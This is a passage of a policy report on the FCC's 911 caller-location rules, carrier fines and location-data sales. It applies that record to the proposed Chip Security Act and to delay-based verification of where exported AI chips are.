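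T-Mobile, Verizon and AT&T preferred the phone software but wanted a slower schedule. They offered to locate callers to within 3 meters on 50 percent of calls nationwide in 2021, 70 percent in 2023 and 80 percent in 2025. In a test that ended in February 2020, Google's emergency location software had come within 3 meters on more than half of calls. T-Mobile estimated a rate of about 55 percent for Google's and Apple's software combined, although Apple's had not yet been tested in the test bed.

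The FCC rejected the carriers' proposal, saying that they had raised it too late and that emergency crews would waste time on the wrong floors if heights were unreliable half the time. It also preferred to start in the big cities, because the 50 largest markets contained more than 84 percent of the census areas where buildings averaged three or more stories.

The second argument had some merit, but even an inaccurate height can help responders. The 2019 order already required carriers to give call centers, on request, the range within which they were 90 percent confident the caller would be found. In a forty-story tower, a range of 10 meters either way would narrow the search to about seven floors. The carriers did have good reason to doubt that the pressure-based systems could reach most customers quickly. AT&T said that only 26 percent of Android devices could take the necessary upgrade.

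### The 2021 settlements

In February 2021, two months before the first deadline, the three remaining national carriers asked for more time. They blamed the pandemic, which had stopped testers from entering buildings. Fierce Network's *Commissioners say FCC let carriers off the hook* (2021) reports that each wanted another 18 months. The FCC investigated and settled with all three on June 3.

Each carrier paid $100,000 and got until April 3, 2022 to meet the 3-meter standard in the 25 largest markets. In return, it had to start sending any available height data to call centers nationwide within seven days. The International Association of Fire Chiefs (2021) lists further conditions, including a first round of tests in one market within 30 days.

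The association described this as a denial of the 18-month extension, but the carriers received 12 of those 18 months. Commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington criticized the settlements, pointing out that the full FCC had found the standard feasible and estimated that it could save more than 10,000 lives a year. The payments were too small to deter a national carrier from missing a deadline.

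The early nationwide data was a concession, since the rules did not require it outside the largest markets until 2023 or 2025. The FCC's order that carriers send heights nationwide before they met the standard is also hard to reconcile with its argument a year earlier, when it refused a plan to do the same.

Google's and Apple's software went through the test bed between December 2021 and May 2022. On June 2, 2022, all three carriers certified that they had met the standard by April 3, about a year after the original deadline. They had used the phone software that the FCC judged inadequate in 2020. This suggests that the FCC was right to keep the 80 percent figure, because the carriers' own schedule would not have required it until 2025. But CTIA reported only that the two companies' software met the standard "together", and the FCC received the detailed results in confidence.

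A fourth company, DISH, began offering 5G voice service in two of the 25 largest markets in January 2023 without vertical location, and then launched in others. It settled with the FCC for $100,000 in November 2024.

### Why the height does not give the floor

The 2019 order requires carriers to report height above ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is a smooth mathematical surface that approximates the shape of the Earth, and satellite navigation systems measure height from it. Along much of the US Atlantic coast it lies roughly 30 meters above sea level, so a person on the beach there has a negative height above ellipsoid.

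Take a street 8 meters above sea level in a coastal city where the ellipsoid is 30 meters above sea level. The street's height above ellipsoid is −22 meters. A caller 30 meters above the street has a height of 8 meters, and that is the number the call center receives. A dispatcher who took it as the height above the street would send the crew to the third or fourth floor. To get the right answer, someone has to subtract the height of the ground:

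height above ground = 8 − (−22) = 30 meters

A caller 30 meters above the street is on the eleventh floor if each floor is 3 meters high, counting the ground floor as the first. If the building has a 6-meter lobby and 4 meters between the floors above it, the caller is on the eighth floor. In Denver, which is about 1,600 meters above sea level, the reported height for a caller 30 meters above the street would be more than 1,600 meters.

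APCO wanted carriers to send a floor number, arguing that call centers had neither the money to convert height measurements nor the three-dimensional maps to display them. The FCC answered that no database recorded the height and label of every floor. Some buildings skip the thirteenth floor, and others begin with a lobby or mezzanine. The FCC chose height above ellipsoid because emerging international standards for phone location were using it.

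A firefighters' association and a fire chiefs' association supported the FCC. A firefighter carrying a device that shows the same kind of height can climb until it matches the caller's, without knowing the floor. The firefighters' association ran tests with NextNav's technology in 2014, and crews found people faster with height information than without it. Height also remains useful if the crew enters on an unfamiliar level or a floor has collapsed.

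These were good reasons not to require a floor number, but they didn't justify letting carriers omit height above ground. Calculating that height requires only a terrain map and a subtraction, which a few carriers could do more cheaply than thousands of call centers. The FCC had asked about this option but left industry and public safety to work out the conversion. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel criticized the order for not requiring an address with a floor or room, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC adopts new rules for Z-axis vertical location of wireless 911 callers*. In January 2024, more than four years later, APCO told the FCC that few call centers could even explore how to use the heights they received.

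### The proposals of March 2025

In March 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers send height above ground along with height above ellipsoid. National carriers would have 12 months to comply after the rule took effect, and smaller carriers would have 24. Carriers would still have to give a floor number only when they had one, but the FCC asked whether to require a floor estimate with every call.

The US Geological Survey offers free terrain maps for the whole country, with a measurement about every 10 meters. The conversion can still add an error, because it depends on the caller's horizontal position. If the ground slopes by 10 percent and the position is 50 meters off in the direction of the slope, the server subtracts a ground height that is off by 5 meters. A height that met the 3-meter standard could then place the caller one or two floors from the correct one. The FCC asked how carriers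 should calculate and report this extra uncertainty.

The second proposal would change how carriers pass the test. In 2022, carriers weighted the results for each type of area by its share of live 911 calls. Most calls came from suburbs, so the results from dense urban areas, where height matters most, counted for little. Under the proposal, a technology would have to place 80 percent of calls within 3 meters in each type of area (dense urban, urban, suburban and rural). National carriers would have 24 months, and smaller carriers 36, to use technology that passed this test or provide addresses with a floor or room.

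Carriers could still average across phones. If 60 percent of a carrier's customers had phones that met the 3-meter standard on 90 percent of calls, and the rest had phones that met it on only 65 percent, the combined figure would be exactly 80 percent, and the carrier would pass even though the second group's phones failed. The FCC asked whether it should treat Google's and Apple's software as separate technologies, which would prevent this averaging.

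Outsiders could not check the 2022 results. Under the proposals, smaller carriers, APCO, NENA and the association of state 911 administrators could obtain the full data for free within 30 days. The three associations could also challenge a technology's approval up to 60 days after a carrier certified compliance. They would have to keep the data confidential and could dispute only whether the testing followed the rules. The FCC asked whether to presume that test reports should be public. Public reports would let call centers see how well a system works in buildings like theirs, but might discourage companies from submitting their technology for testing.

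The FCC proposed dropping some obsolete reporting duties. It also asked whether to repeal the old Phase II rules as outdated, but did not yet propose doing so. Those rules contain the county-level accuracy standard, so repealing them without a local replacement would again let carriers offset poor results in one place with good results in another.

The comment period ended in July 2025, and no final order on these proposals had appeared by early December 2026. In May 2026, FCC staff let T-Mobile use Europe's Galileo satellites alongside GPS to locate 911 callers. The staff applied conditions from the 2015 order and accepted T-Mobile's certification without requiring the company to submit its test data. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), adopted that June, belongs to separate proceedings on 911 networks and their reliability.

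## Effects beyond emergency calls

The GPS receivers that carriers put into phones to locate 911 callers now have many other uses. For *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2019), O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of location services in 2018. About two-thirds used them at least once a month for driving or walking directions, and a quarter used them to hail rides. The evidence supports the claim that the FCC's rules brought GPS to some carriers' phones several years early, but not that the rules are the reason nearly every phone has it now.

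### The case for the rules

Most carriers could not locate callers when the FCC adopted its mandate in 1996, and O'Connor and colleagues write that carriers had to invest heavily to comply. Location-technology firms invested too, and Qualcomm bought one of them, SnapTrack, for its assisted GPS. But SnapTrack had started work in the mid-1990s, around the time the FCC first proposed locating callers, so the company may have had motives besides the rule.

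Many carriers tried to earn back some of their investment by offering "finder services", which listed nearby points of interest on request. Few customers wanted them, and the carriers soon dropped them. This strengthens the case that the rules mattered, because carriers bound by the FCC's phone quotas put a receiver in every phone even though such low demand gave them no obvious commercial reason to.

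The timing is also consistent with the quotas having sped up the adoption of location-capable phones. About 95 percent of customers at the large carriers under the quotas had such phones by mid-2007. The GSM carriers, which located callers with tower equipment and had no phone quota, were still moving to phones with assisted GPS in 2011.

Worldwide shipments show a similar gap. MundoGEO's *Berg Insight says GPS-enabled handset shipments will reach 560 million in 2012* (2008) reports the research firm Berg Insight's estimate that 175 million GPS phones shipped in 2007. GIM International's *Shipments of GPS-enabled Handsets Jump* (2009) reports Berg's count of 78 million GPS phones shipped in 2008 for GSM and its third-generation successor, WCDMA. That was 178.6 percent more than in 2007, which implies about 28 million such phones in 2007.

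Digitimes' *Shipments of GPS-enabled handsets almost doubles in 2009, says Berg Insight* continues the GSM series. Microwave Journal's *GPS enabled handsets expected to bypass the economic downturn* gives the later totals, a forecast by another firm, ABI Research, of 240 million GPS phones in 2009, 6.4 percent more than in 2008.

| Year | GPS phones, all networks | GPS phones, GSM and WCDMA | GSM and WCDMA share |
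|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 175 million | 28 million | 16% |
| 2008 | About 226 million | 78 million | 35% |
| 2009 | 240 million (forecast) | 150 million | 63% |

The last two shares are rough because they combine figures from two firms, but the change is still large. Most of the world's mobile subscribers used GSM phones, but only about a sixth of the phones shipped with GPS in 2007 were for GSM. Most of the rest were for CDMA.

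### Why other phones gained GPS

CDMA carriers had technical reasons to choose GPS regardless of the FCC's rules, and carriers in Japan and South Korea, where those rules did not apply, also used CDMA. Microwave Journal's *Global navigation satellite system receiver shipments to increase seven fold*, which reports an ABI forecast for 2011, places the fastest growth up to that time in North America and parts of Asia. Both the American rule and the technology therefore contributed to the early lead of CDMA phones.

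The first phone with GPS was the Benefon Esc!, a Finnish GSM phone that went on sale in 1999, two years before the first American quota. It did not start a mass market, though. Berg dated the "breakthrough" for GPS outside CDMA to 2007, when Nokia and others launched successful models. European law did not require smartphones to provide their own location data until 2022, so it cannot explain those launches.

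Maps and apps are a better explanation. O'Connor and colleagues date the widespread use of location services from 2007 and credit the first iPhone with starting the production of GPS smartphones. That iPhone had no GPS receiver, and Apple added one in the iPhone 3G in 2008. But Google was already testing a version of its maps that estimated a phone's position from cell towers, so people could want location services before their phones had GPS. By 2009, five of the ten best-selling iPhone apps in Britain, France and Germany involved navigation or location, according to *GSA releases GNSS market report 2010*, a notice from the European Union's space agency, EUSPA.

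Phone makers also found GPS easier to add. Microwave Journal's *Availability of combo chipsets will drive mass market integration* reports that Broadcom, Texas Instruments and other suppliers were expected to offer chips in 2009 that combined GPS with other radios, such as Bluetooth. Combining them saves space and money. ABI expected these chips to make GPS a standard feature.

Regulation still played a part. Softpedia's *25% of WCDMA Handsets to Include GPS by 2008* quotes an ABI analyst who gave four reasons for putting GPS into WCDMA phones:

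- Several regions had rules on locating emergency calls.
- CDMA carriers, which had sold GPS phones since 2002, were starting to offer location services.
- Carriers wanted more revenue from data to recover the cost of their 3G licenses.
- Consumers wanted portable navigation.

The second reason suggests that the quotas also had an indirect effect. They helped put receivers into CDMA phones, CDMA carriers then sold services that used the receivers, and GSM carriers had to compete. The FCC's later rule letting network-based carriers count GPS phones toward their accuracy figures cannot have caused the 2007 breakthrough, because AT&T and the public safety groups negotiated that rule in 2008.

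### How many years the rules may have gained

The large American carriers under the quotas had to make all their new phones location-capable by deadlines between the end of 2002 and the end of 2004. According to GIM International, GPS was standard on the leading makers' new smartphones by April 2009 but had yet to reach mid-range models. Those mid-range models therefore trailed the carriers' deadlines by at least four to six years.

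That gap overstates the rules' effect to the extent that CDMA carriers would have adopted GPS anyway, but understates it if chips developed for the American market made GPS cheaper in countries without a location rule. Such a spillover is possible because phone makers and chip companies sell the same designs in many countries. Shipment figures alone cannot separate these influences.

The rules probably sped up the development of assisted GPS and its adoption by American CDMA carriers, but they do not explain well why GPS became universal in phones. By the end of the 2000s, phone makers had strong commercial reasons to include it, and they were also including it in phones sold in countries with no such rule.

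### Estimates of lives saved

The FCC has estimated that better indoor location could save more than 10,000 lives a year. In its 2015 order it relied on a study of ambulance calls in the Salt Lake City area that linked faster responses to fewer deaths. The FCC assumed that its rules would cut response times by one minute and applied the study's result to the whole country.

This forecast depends heavily on the assumed one-minute saving. Many callers can say where they are, so a more accurate location saves them little or no time. Suppose that accurate location saves nothing on 19 calls in 20 and six minutes on the other, which is the delay that call center staff in Fairfax described. The average saving is then 18 seconds, and if deaths fall in proportion to the time saved, the estimate drops from 10,000 lives saved to about 3,000.

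Results from one metropolitan area also may not hold elsewhere, because distances, traffic and hospitals differ. The estimate covers improvements to indoor location, so it does not measure how many lives the original GPS phones saved.

O'Connor and colleagues estimated the monetary value of many benefits of GPS but not of faster emergency response, because they lacked the data. They cite a 2011 survey that asked students at two European universities how much extra they would pay for various location services. More than 45 percent said they would add up to 25 percent to their phone costs for a good emergency service. Students' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what people would pay, and Nextel's large customers had turned down most of the free GPS phones it offered them.

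Call centers gained Phase II service at different times, which allows a more direct test. Researchers could compare response times and deaths in each area before and after the service began, using areas still waiting for it as a control group. They would have to account for the possibility that better-funded call centers upgraded first and were also improving in other ways.

### The consent rule of 1999

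Congress anticipated that carriers might use location data for more than emergencies. The Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act, which President Clinton signed on October 26, 1999, lets a carrier disclose the location of a customer's call without permission to emergency dispatchers and responders; to a legal guardian or family member in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury; and to companies that manage information or databases, but only to help deliver emergency services. To disclose it to anyone else, the carrier needs the customer's "express prior authorization".

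The Act restricted what carriers could do with a location once they had it. It did not require phones to check who was asking for their location or why, and neither did the engineers who designed one of the main location protocols.

The RRLP protocol was developed so that GSM networks could meet the American 911 requirements. The network sends the phone a request, and the phone measures signals from GPS satellites or nearby towers, then returns either the raw measurements or a finished position. RRLP has no authentication, so the phone does not verify that the sender is entitled to the information. The request can arrive even when the owner is not making a call.

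At a hacker conference in 2009, the programmer Harald Welte showed that many high-end smartphones would send their GPS positions to the carrier in this way. Police could use the same function to find a suspect's phone. Welte did not establish how often anyone made such requests. The FCC's rules required a location only for 911 calls, so phones that answered only during those calls would have satisfied the rules.

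### The sale of customers' locations

Until 2019 the large carriers sold access to their customers' locations, through intermediaries known as aggregators, to companies such as roadside assistance services. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) describes how the data was misused. A company called Securus offered to locate phones for law enforcement officers, who were supposed to upload a warrant or similar authorization. According to news reports in 2018, a Missouri sheriff obtained locations after uploading irrelevant documents.

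*Verizon cannot claw back its $47mn location data fine* (Constantin, 2026) recounts two other failures. LocationSmart, an aggregator, left a demonstration online that could find almost any mobile phone in North America. Reporters paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a test phone, and he found it.

The location data described in the Supreme Court's opinion comes from cell towers. A phone regularly contacts the nearest tower, and the carrier knows where its towers are, so it can estimate the phone's location, though often no more precisely than under Phase I. Carriers would have had this information without any 911 rule, because a mobile network has to know roughly where a phone is to connect its calls.

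The case therefore does not establish that carriers sold GPS positions they had measured for 911 calls. The 911 rules may have contributed indirectly to the sale of location data, by giving carriers location systems whose cost they wanted to recover. But tower data and the demand for services such as roadside assistance could have led carriers to sell location data without the rules.

The FCC told the carriers in February 2020 that they had apparently broken the law by failing to protect customers' locations. It fined them in April 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) gives the amounts as roughly $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint, which T-Mobile had bought by then. The total of $196 million is 70 times the $2.8 million in fines that the FCC proposed in 2007 for carriers that missed the GPS phone quota.

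### The Supreme Court's ruling on FCC fines

The carriers paid all four fines and then challenged them in court, arguing that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, agreed with AT&T and canceled its fine. Appeals courts in New York and Washington, D.C., upheld the others.

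On June 4, 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one. Its decision turned on how the FCC's usual procedure for fines works:

- The FCC sends the company a notice that sets out the suspected violation.
- The company replies in writing.
- The FCC decides whether the company is liable and issues an order stating the fine.
- The company can pay and appeal to a court that has no jury and largely defers to the FCC on the facts. Or it can decline to pay.
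- If it does not pay, the Justice Department may sue within five years of the order, but does not have to.
- In that lawsuit the government must prove its case from the beginning, and the company can ask for a jury.

The Court found no violation of the Seventh Amendment because a jury can decide the case before anyone has to pay. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the orders "did not create an obligation to pay". The FCC cannot seize a company's assets or hold an unpaid order against it in other proceedings, and an unpaid fine earns no interest. In 2024 the Court had ruled against the Securities and Exchange Commission because that agency could collect its penalties without a jury trial, for example by taking money from a person's wages.

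The ruling upheld the FCC's procedure but weakened its fines. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* (2026) reports that the government had conceded during the case that companies do not have to pay right away. In its orders, the FCC had said that payment "shall be made" within 30 days.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the Court's reading of the law for future cases but dissented because it gave AT&T and Verizon no relief. He pointed out that no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a lawsuit, and that many courts had refused to let companies challenge the FCC's legal conclusions. His objection is fair, since the carriers had good reason to think they had to pay. The majority left open whether the carriers could get their money back.

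Most of the carriers' attempts to recover their FCC fines have failed so far. The Supreme Court refused in August to help Verizon seek a refund, and on December 7 it rejected T-Mobile's request over $92 million, according to *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund* (Neenan, 2026). AT&T is in a better position because the Court sent its case back to the Fifth Circuit, which will hear arguments on February 2, 2027.

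### What the ruling means for FCC rules

A carrier that misses a 911 location deadline now knows it can leave a fine unpaid until the government wins in court. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may do so. *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the Justice Department's choice to sue the "practical gateway to enforcement". The department has its own priorities and may not want to assign lawyers to a case over a small fine.

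If the Justice Department had a 50 percent chance of suing over a fine like Sprint Nextel's $1.3 million and an 80 percent chance of winning, a carrier that refused to pay would expect to lose about $520,000 (0.5 × 0.8 × $1.3 million), plus its legal costs. A trial could also cost the government a large part of what it hoped to collect. Fines of that size would deter a national carrier even less than they did in 2007.

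The government would also have to prove the violation, and the carrier could dispute the facts and the FCC's reading of the rule. A missed phone quota would be fairly easy to prove, because carriers reported their own shares of location-capable phones. A missed accuracy target could be much harder to prove, because a jury might have to judge whether the carrier tested in suitable buildings and correctly combined the test results with its live-call data.

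The FCC also risks acting too late, since Morgan Lewis notes that it generally has one year to bring an enforcement action. U.S. Cellular had reached the 95 percent phone quota about a year before the FCC proposed to fine it in August 2007, so a slower decision might have come too late.

The FCC still has considerable power over carriers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) notes that long investigations often lead companies to settle. The FCC obtained many of carriers' firmest commitments on 911 location through settlements and conditions on corporate deals, which did not depend on collecting a contested fine. If a carrier later asks the FCC to approve a merger, the agency cannot hold an unpaid fine against it. The agency can still consider the missed deadline behind the fine, but the carrier can contest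 the facts again.

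## What the record implies for locating AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has no routine way to find out where exported chips go. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks against chip smuggling, points out that the controls govern sales but do not verify where the chips end up. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through the same two countries under false paperwork. Investigators reconstructed both routes months or years later from shipping and payment records.

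The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can inspect a buyer's data center, but inspectors can be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that they shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

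Several researchers and members of Congress therefore want location verification, which means checking where a chip is without relying only on its holder's word. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested that regulators could use these checks to decide what to investigate and to look for stolen or missing chips.

### Timing a signed reply

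GPS, the method most phones use, does not suit AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center, and that someone who controls the building can feed a receiver false ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that newer satellite services with authenticated signals, such as one from Europe's Galileo system, may resist such spoofing better, but the signals would still have to reach the chip.

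The leading alternative is delay-based verification, which uses the time a message takes to travel between the chip and a trusted computer called a landmark server:

- The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
- The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends back the result.
- The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
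- The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ v t / 2

Light in glass fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the request, the signal can have traveled at most 2,000 kilometers out and back, so the responder must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server.

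The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables do not run straight and routers and signing take time. Suppose a chip is 500 kilometers away, the cable is 750 kilometers long, and the equipment adds one millisecond. The reply takes 8.5 milliseconds, so the server can conclude only that the chip is within 850 kilometers. If several servers measure the delay, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

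An operator can delay the reply or route it indirectly, but the added time only enlarges the circle. The operator cannot make a chip look nearer than it is, because the chip would have to sign the random number before receiving it. A computer beside the server cannot reply for a distant chip either, because it lacks the key and would have to forward the number to the chip and wait.

This guarantee holds only for the upper limit, and some systems try to estimate the actual position instead. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private cables and fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. If a server calculates distance using 100 kilometers per millisecond for ordinary internet traffic, it will place a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds within 500 kilometers. A chip on a direct cable could be twice as far away. Radio waves are even faster, covering almost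 300 kilometers per millisecond in air. A cautious verifier would use that speed, which widens the circle's radius to 1,500 kilometers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes ping-based tracking as having relatively low precision. Whether that matters depends on the location. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply over fiber in less than 19 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China. Cautiously assuming that the signal travels at radio speed lowers the limit to about 12.5 milliseconds. A server 150 kilometers from the Chinese border would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds, or one millisecond at radio speed, and delays from ordinary network equipment could easily exceed that. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online essay, argues that needing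 trusted servers close to every chip might make the method too expensive in some regions.

The cost to the whole industry looks modest. Relying on the IAPS report, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the software built into the chip) would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have already built a simple version for Nvidia's H100 chip.

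### Copied keys and silent chips

Delay-based verification locates whatever device holds the key. If a smuggler copies the key out of a chip, a small computer in Singapore can sign the replies while the chip works in China. The replies would be quick and correctly signed, so the check would pass. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, write that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognizing each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

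The landmark servers also have to be trustworthy, because someone who takes control of one can record false times without touching a chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer at the chip company Rambus who considers the problem solvable if the connection is authenticated.

The simplest way to evade verification is to disconnect the chip from the landmark servers. Training an AI model requires fast links between the chips in a data center, but not a connection to those servers. A chip in a crate cannot respond either, so the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. In the Los Angeles case, the chips allegedly went through freight forwarders, so they might never have responded to a check. Delay-based verification can therefore locate the chips that respond, but investigators have to find out why the others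 do not.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the text from its House sponsor, suggested that if tracking improved the detection of smuggling, export controls could become more flexible, allowing exporters to make larger and faster shipments to more partner countries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Chairman Brian Mast said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

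*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

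Despite its name, a chip security mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The options include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations by a company that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce decides which to require. It could accept audits alone and leave the chips unchanged.

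The committee allowed much more time than the 2025 bill, in which the main deadline and the deadline for rules on reporting suspected diversion or tampering were both 180 days. Commerce must also study stronger mechanisms, but the study is now due after two years instead of one. Commerce then has up to two more years in which it "may" require them, where the earlier wording was "shall". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that four years is far too long and that inspections should be random, since a buyer with notice could move evidence. The criticism about inspections is hard to answer, given the alleged deception in the Super Micro case.

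The wording changed again in late June, when Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) removed "to the maximum extent practicable" and tied the requirement to recommendations that Commerce would send Congress within 210 days. The amendment let Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and company, and made the rule on reporting failures optional. It also stated that it does not direct Commerce to require either a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware or a feature that could disable a chip.

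Lawmakers meanwhile sought to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Beijing objected in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

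On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) wrote the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to include all three, and that leaders might release the final text within days. The Act was then close to passage. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott's committee the same day that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

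### What the industry says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

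Foster's account is secondhand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but Nvidia's own products make it believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on communication delays between chips and Nvidia's own servers.

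On November 30, 2026, days before Huang's Senate appearance, Nvidia went further and announced new compliance programs (Bangura, *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs*, 2026). Mainly, they require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

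This is good evidence that Nvidia can check the location of chips whose owners cooperate. It does not show whether the software can withstand a determined smuggler. The requirement also covers only one class of customer, while Nvidia sells through server builders and distributors as well, who pass chips on to a wide network of resellers. Nvidia can change or drop its policy unless a law requires it.

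Nvidia has publicly objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware". Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, answers that the bill explicitly forbids them. That overstates the quoted clause, which only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch. Still, measuring how long a chip takes to reply does not require the power to switch it off.

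The association's complaint resembles the carriers' argument in 1994 that location technology was unproven. The carriers were partly right, since E-OTD failed, but two other methods worked. Because the technology was untested, it made more sense to require early trials than to forgo a rule.

### Who would have to comply, and how precisely

Avellar and Grunewald compare chip verification with nuclear inspections, which missed Iraq's secret weapons program partly because inspectors concentrated on declared facilities. The comparison with the 911 rules that follows is this report's own inference from the text of the bill and the FCC's record, and none of the sources makes it.

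The FCC put the duty on carriers, which could sell only the phones that manufacturers built. The chip bill could instead put the duty on chip designers. Huizenga's June text exempts factories that make chips to other companies' designs but not the designers, and it lets Commerce demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale or export. Nvidia writes its chips' firmware, so it could not blame a supplier the way Nextel blamed Motorola.

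With AI chips, the difficulty comes after the sale, because Nvidia can build a location feature but does not control who ends up with the chip. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current rules, neither Nvidia nor a server builder is responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable, but prosecuting them may require extradition. A rule on chips therefore needs to require the designer to provide a working feature and each holder to keep the chip responding to location checks or explain why it doesn't.

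Commerce would have one advantage over the FCC, whose fines for missing the phone quota came too late to speed up compliance. Because the bill's requirement applies to exports, Commerce could refuse further shipments to a company that had lost track of chips it already received.

Locating chips requires far less precision than locating 911 callers. A 300-meter error can send an ambulance to the wrong street, but an export officer usually needs to know only the country. Delay-based verification is therefore adequate for most data centers far from a restricted country, though it would be useless for finding a caller. The bill, however, sets no distance or other figure. The FCC's figures had many faults, but testers could measure against them, and the agency could say that a carrier at 81 percent had missed a requirement of 95 percent.

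The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" warrants particular caution because a similar condition makes the FCC's address requirement hard to enforce, and very few calls carry an address. The June text replaces the phrase with a link to Commerce's recommendations, which would be an improvement if those recommendations contained numbers.

### Who chooses the method

The FCC let carriers use any method that met its accuracy figures. Under the chip bill, Commerce chooses the method, and could end up writing a design standard that prescribes, for example, one kind of landmark server. It could also follow the FCC and set a result that audits, pings and attestations all have to achieve.

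Without such a result, the options are hard to compare. A weekly ping might reveal a missing chip within days, but an annual audit could take a year. An attestation depends on the honesty and records of the company that signs it. If all three count equally, companies have an incentive to ask for the cheapest. Carriers faced a similar choice when the FCC let coordinates count as much as an address, and they stopped paying for their address database.

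In 1996, the FCC set a target that no carrier could yet meet and gave carriers five years to meet it. The bill instead calls for techniques that are already feasible when it becomes law, and the June text would not direct Commerce to require hardware changes. The bill is therefore more like the FCC's height rule, which used sensors that phones already had, than the GPS quotas. This approach makes a one-year deadline more realistic, but it delays better protection for the keys, which may require new hardware.

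### Chips already abroad and chips from other makers

The GPS quotas eventually covered nearly every phone that a carrier's customers used. The chip bill applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already in a foreign data center can stay there without a mechanism.

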